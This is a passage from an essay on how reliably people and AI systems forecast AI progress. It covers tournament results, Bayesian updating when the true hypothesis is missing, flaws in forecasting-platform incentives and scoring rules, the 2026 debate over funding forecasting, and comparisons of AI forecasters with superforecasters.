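This looks like the habit of expecting little change, although the same people expected too much change in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did worse than a simple rule that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The groups' median forecasts did better. There is weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

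The third set is a survey about what AI would do in 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how it ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 people, of whom 413 appear in the final ranking. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

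| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

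These forecasters did well on benchmarks overall. Their worst error was underestimating revenue, even though they were probably more excited about AI than almost any other group. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because tripling the correct figure still gives just $19.2 billion. They were also overconfident. Among those who gave an 80% confidence range for revenue, only 58% had a range that included the right answer.

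The survey's forecasters were looking only one year ahead, while the XPT's were looking two or three, so the horizon may explain much of the difference in their accuracy. That difference therefore doesn't establish that people who expect fast progress make better forecasts. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the research-related benchmarks than people who expected them later, but chance alone would often produce a gap of that size (p = 0.39).

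The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, since the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level machines was 2030, one could "naively" conclude that the world is on track for 2030. That caveat is warranted because forecasters with later dates were just as accurate, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

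One response is that forecasters don't need a long track record, because probability theory already describes how to reason well. They can list the hypotheses, give each one a probability, and update with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each probability by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Sempere accepts this as a good model of a perfect reasoner with unlimited memory and computing power, whose list contains the truth. But people's memory and computing power are limited, and their lists can leave out the truth. His example of a missing hypothesis is the rise of large language models, which observers in general, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to predict.

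Suppose that in 2018 a forecaster gives a 50% chance that powerful AI will come from programs that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, and 50% that it will come from programs that reason with explicit logic. Then a program trained to predict text starts writing good essays. She would have given this a 1% chance if the trial-and-error view were right and 0.1% if the logic view were right. Bayes' rule raises her probability for the trial-and-error view to 91% (0.005 / 0.0055), even though what happened was very unlikely under that view too.

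Under her two hypotheses together, the event had a probability of only 0.55%. A forecaster who tracks this figure can at least notice that something is wrong.

She could have kept 10% in reserve for "something else". But then she has to decide how likely the good essays would be if "something else" were true. The reserve rises to 80% if she says 20%, but only to 29% if she says 2%. Nobody can work out the right figure for an undescribed hypothesis, and after the event it is easy to pick one that makes her look good.

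I think this objection is strongest for questions about how AI might cause harm or what kind of system will matter.

Knowing what kind of program will do the work matters much less for forecasting next year's score on a mathematics test than for long-run forecasts, since a forecaster can extend the trend.

### Weighting people or tracking hypotheses

Sempere suggests a few strategies for anyone who still wants to use forecasting. He calls the first a "Faustian bargain". You ask many short-term and long-term questions about AI, wait for the short-term ones to resolve, and give more weight to the long-term forecasts of the people who did best. A version that takes less work is to find the top forecasters in Metaculus's AI categories and publish their views on the bigger questions. The bargain is that you get a clear answer now by assuming that short-term forecasting skill carries over to the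 long run.

Disappointingly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the XPT between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. If the most and least accurate forecasters hold similar views, giving the accurate ones more weight barely changes the overall forecast. The lack of correlation may be partly because the participants were so similar in skill, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

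The result also depends on which questions you count. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts deserve about equal weight. On the four AI results in the table above, the experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But multiplying them treats the four results as independent, when all of them reflect AI improving faster than expected. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1, which is still a reason to lean towards the experts and their earlier date for advanced AI.

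In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute says it wants to find the most accurate forecasters on its newer AI panel and see what they believe about other topics. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a comparison of short-term accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years. For now, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Short-term accuracy seems reasonable as one input when deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust, particularly if the short-term questions are about AI, but it can't yet justify ignoring people with weaker records and good arguments.

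Sempere's second strategy is to track ideas instead of people. You write down rival hypotheses about AI, state what each one predicts, and update as evidence arrives. If someone thinks of a new hypothesis later, you add it and work out how well it would have predicted the evidence so far. You also turn pundits' worldviews into probabilities and listen to them less when their predictions fail. Sempere hopes this might let you see things coming six months to two years sooner, and that this would make it worthwhile.

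Adding hypotheses late is risky because people usually invent them to fit what has just happened. Such a hypothesis will fit the evidence perfectly, so it needs a low starting probability, but whoever chooses that probability already knows what happened. So it makes sense to judge a new hypothesis mainly on what happens after it is added.

Like proxy questions, tracking hypotheses works only if the hypotheses disagree about the near future. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines early scored about the same as those who expected them late, so a year of results would have persuaded hardly anyone to switch views. Tracking hypotheses still has an advantage over weighting people because it can show when every view on the list is doing badly, whereas a ranking of forecasters always puts someone first.

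It is a lot of work, though, and few people seem to have done it. Tetlock once received a grant to convert prominent pundits' vague predictions into explicit numbers. Sempere couldn't find out what became of the project and suspects it never happened.

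## What forecasters are rewarded for and whether anyone uses the answer

Skilled forecasters can give a misleading answer to a well-written question if they aren't rewarded for honesty. Sempere gives the example of a bet on whether AI will bring "unimaginable wealth". If it does, the winners will be rich anyway, so their winnings will mean little to them. Bettors therefore have an incentive to answer "no".

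Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 50%, and that a dollar will be worth a tenth as much to her afterwards. A contract pays $1 if the wealth arrives. If she buys it at a price of q, she either gains 1 − q in devalued dollars or loses q in ordinary ones. She breaks even when

0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.5 × q

which gives q = 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 cents. Anyone who reads the price as a probability will conclude that she believes 9%. The error goes the other way if the event makes money more valuable. Someone who expects a dollar to be worth twice as much to him after AI takes his job would pay up to 18 cents for a contract on a job loss he thinks is 10% likely, much as people pay for insurance.

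Forecasters can also stop caring about points before a question resolves. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a comment by Misha Yagudin on whether the American government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He wrote that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. This gave him a reason to overstate the probability of a suit.

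### What the scores encourage

Many platforms rank forecasters against each other, so helping the others hurts your own standing. Suppose Ann finds evidence that makes an event 90% likely, while everyone else says 50%. If it happens, her Brier score is 0.01 and theirs is 0.25. If she posts her evidence and they move to 80%, the combined forecast is much better, but their score improves to 0.04 and her lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.03.

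Sempere and Lawsen found that the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. One top-ten forecaster told them that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realizing that it was better not to share. The organizers of the Metaculus AI tournament, which had $50,000 in prizes, eventually required at least three comments from each participant. Low comment rates don't prove that the incentives discourage commenting, since writing comments also takes time.

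Other scores reward quantity. Under the points system Metaculus had in 2021, one of the paper's two authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community forecast on every question. Copying also works when the score compares you with the average forecaster. Suppose one person says 20%, another says 60%, and a third copies their average of 40%. If lower scores are better, the third person beats the average score of the other two without knowing anything about the question, by 0.36 to 0.40 if the event happens and 0.16 to 0.20 if it doesn't. Her forecast adds no information, and if she rarely updates it, it slows the crowd's response to news.

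Averaging scores over only the questions a forecaster chooses to answer creates a different problem, because it can discourage her from answering uncertain ones. If her average Brier score is 0.09, where lower is better, she should expect it to get worse when she answers any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. A perfectly informed forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the expected score rises as the probability approaches 50%. Many of the AI questions people most want answered are in that range.

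Prizes for the top few places encourage forecasters to gamble, because finishing near the top takes luck as well as accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true odds and 30 others had to guess them. That player reached the top three 13.5% of the time when answering honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two answers. The incentive to distort answers was much weaker in tournaments of more than about ten questions.

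The largest distortion was on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, the site where Samotsvety made its name. Both multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's life in which she had a forecast, and that life ended when the question resolved. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" within two weeks and will otherwise run for a year and resolve "no". If "yes" comes early, those two weeks count as the whole question, but otherwise they count as 2/52 of it. With a forecast of p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards, the expected score is

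0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest at p = 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore say 74%. Many questions about whether something will happen by a deadline have roughly this shape. The repair is simple: if a question closes after 4% of its planned time, it should carry 4% of the weight. Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told the authors that it already knew about the flaw and that its superforecasters' in-house platform used a proper rule.

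### Pay, and some remedies

Most platforms don't pay forecasters, and Sempere says that even the well-funded ones pay badly. Forecasting is therefore mostly a hobby, and people spend little time on each question. Half an hour of reading is enough for some questions, but some questions about AI probably need weeks. Good hobbyists also tend to quit as their careers advance and an evening of forecasting costs them more in lost income. Sempere sees the same turnover among the staff of forecasting projects, which often end when the person running them leaves.

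One remedy is to score teams, so that everyone in a team gains when one member shares what she knows. Another is to pay each person for the crowd's accuracy as well as her own. If Ann's penalty were her own Brier score plus everyone else's, sharing her evidence would cut it from 0.26 to 0.05. But the total payout would then depend on how accurate people turn out to be, so a funder couldn't set the budget in advance. If the funder instead fixes the prize money and divides it according to score, forecasters are again competing with one another.

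Funders can also pay experts directly. The Forecasting Research Institute does this, and its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, argues that paying experts is often more useful than a prediction market for long-range or unlikely events.

Sempere has often found it more worthwhile for forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report that includes predictions than to produce predictions alone. A reader who disagrees with one assumption in a report can see roughly how the answer would change, which they couldn't do if given only a probability such as 12%. But these reports are slow and expensive to produce, and Sempere says people rarely write them.

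### Forecasts that nobody needs

An honest, well-researched forecast can still be useless if no decision depends on it. Sempere describes someone thinking of founding a start-up. She can consider how often start-ups succeed, how often her friends' companies have succeeded and how often she succeeds at things in general, then estimate her chance of getting through each step. Suppose success would bring her $5 million, failure nothing, and her current job $400,000 over the same period. If she cares only about expected income, she should leave her job if her chance of success is above 8%, so a forecast that raises her estimate from 5% to 15% changes what she should do.

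The first question Sempere lists from the Metaculus AI tournament was how many papers on language processing would appear on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, between January 2021 and January 2030. Probably no one would act differently if the answer were 100,000 instead of 50,000. Sempere would prefer questions such as whether a particular AI safety research agenda will succeed, or how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own grants. He admits that these might be worse forecasting questions. The success of a research agenda is largely a matter of opinion, so it is harder to settle than a count of papers.

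A year earlier, Sempere had defended forecasting on other grounds in the comments on Emrik's post *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (2022). Emrik argued that people who forecast AI might do more good by working on making it safe. Sempere replied that, for him, forecasting means improving his models of the world, and that he uses probabilities to weed out the inaccurate ones. Even the arXiv question can help with this, because someone with a theory that AI research will stall should expect few papers. Sempere added that forecasts of nuclear risk had affected some decisions, but he didn't say which.

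Emrik sensibly replied that more forecasting is wasted if your current estimate already favours one course of action and nothing you are likely to learn would change that. For example, a founder who puts her chance of success at 40% doesn't need to know whether it is really 35% if she would make the same choice either way.

Sempere's third strategy, meant for a reader with a billionaire's budget, is to start by identifying which decisions need better foresight, accept that the tools for them don't exist yet, and pay to build up someone who can supply those tools. This would bring forecasting closer to its origins in intelligence reports, which officials used to make decisions. This strategy is the least developed of his suggestions, and he doesn't describe what the new kind of forecasting would look like.

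Sempere (2026) still saw the problem in April 2026, writing in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that prediction markets struggle to connect to real decisions and so may turn into casinos. The economist Robin Hanson once hoped that boards would use markets to decide when to fire a chief executive, but Sempere saw little of that spirit on the front page of Kalshi, a large American prediction market. He thinks shares solve the problem, because investors who believe a founder will succeed can back him and profit if they are right. Shares work less well for questions about safety than for whether a company will make money, since an AI company's shares could rise while its products made a catastrophe more likely.

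### The 2026 dispute over funding

In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Marcus Abramovitch argues that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and have little to show for it. Other causes have gotten hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria, but he sees no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. He suspects that donors keep funding forecasting because it is fun and has become part of the community's culture. He also thinks that if forecasts were useful, more of the money would go to teams answering important questions and less to platforms and tools. Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year and has made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, another prediction market. He points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was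 useful.

Rosenberg replied in the comments, disclosing that he heads an institute that depends on this kind of funding. He said its work had informed AI companies' scaling policies and senior American national security officials, but that he couldn't publish most of the details. His best public example is the XPT, a forecasting tournament that predicted AI would soon max out most existing benchmarks. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks and told the institute that the tournament was part of the reason. Rosenberg considers think tanks a fairer comparison than malaria charities, and he concedes that the impact so far is well short of what he had hoped.

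A representative of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organizations, agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, but said most of it had gone to platforms and research. He argued that helping decision-makers directly "was just never funded", so the lack of results is little evidence of whether it works. He said the centre was advising a British minister's team and had worked with leading AI companies. Abramovitch had claimed that the centre had received millions in funding, but accepted the representative's correction.

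A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which has made forecasting grants, took a position between the two, giving his personal view that enthusiasm had exceeded the evidence but that it was too early to call the work a failure. While investigating a grant to a security think tank, he found that almost everyone he spoke to cared less about the forecasts than about the process of making them, which forces people to write useful questions and make their disagreements explicit.

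Rosenberg and the Swift Centre give decent evidence that some important people listen to forecasters, but not that the forecasts improved their decisions, and outsiders can't check the unpublished cases. But most policy research would also fail Abramovitch's standard, because we can rarely know what a government would have done without a given report.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the dispute, had already closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI. According to a commenter on Abramovitch's post, the Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. The commenter expected the change to make the grants more useful, since they would presumably have to meet the same criteria as each fund's other grants. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but still expected at least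 $5 million a year in forecasting grants. Sempere also has a stake in forecasting funding. He disclosed in April that a grant related to his newsletter would not be renewed.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI may make the argument about forecasters' pay obsolete. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a test of a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, asked it for the chance that colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes for $8. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. Alexander thinks a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

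The best systems now seem to be about as accurate as top humans on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest contest between ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The humans won by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be chance (p = 0.935), compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of system still matters a great deal, since four of the ten humans beat every individual bot and a team of all 274 bots trailed the humans by 12 points.

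The other main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

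Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise often. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's Warren Hatch adds that the newer models and the superforecasters answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these are real weaknesses. The institute acknowledged that its 2024 baseline was becoming less reliable and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

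The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of an old baseline, because humans and bots forecast the same new questions. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as still leading "by a large margin", but the latest results no longer support that claim. Hatch still objects that these professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters and don't use its team process. He has invited the leading AI companies to a contest on the same questions under the same rules, so far without success.

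Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices. On half of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters can see the current forecast from a prediction market or forecasting platform, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those forecasts at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries against the prices provided with the questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, weren't significantly better after the correction either.

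A minister or grantmaker will often ask a question that no market covers. When ForecastBench ran its own basic models without the market price, they scored 51.5 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by simply repeating it. The best systems search the web and do far more research, so they should do better than these models without a price, but it is unclear how much better.

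Cheap AI forecasts would still remove several of the obstacles Sempere describes, including forecasters spending less time on dull questions and leaving for better jobs. Rosenberg expects policy researchers to ask exactly what they want to know and to upload confidential documents, which decision-makers have told his institute is especially important. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, suggests in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the real challenge may now be working out how to use forecasts. He thinks a probability alone is little help to decision-makers, who also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it.

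Alexander asked two forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. He says his movement is pouring its money and energy into this goal. The systems answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably too unusual for them and stayed hopeful, though he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasters the first time they challenged his worldview. He may be right to doubt them, since superforecasters have underestimated AI before. But even if the 1% were trustworthy, he couldn't decide from it whether to stop. He would need the chance of a treaty with his movement's campaign and the chance without it. An AI could supply both forecasts for about $16, but only one could ever be scored, because the campaign will either happen or not.
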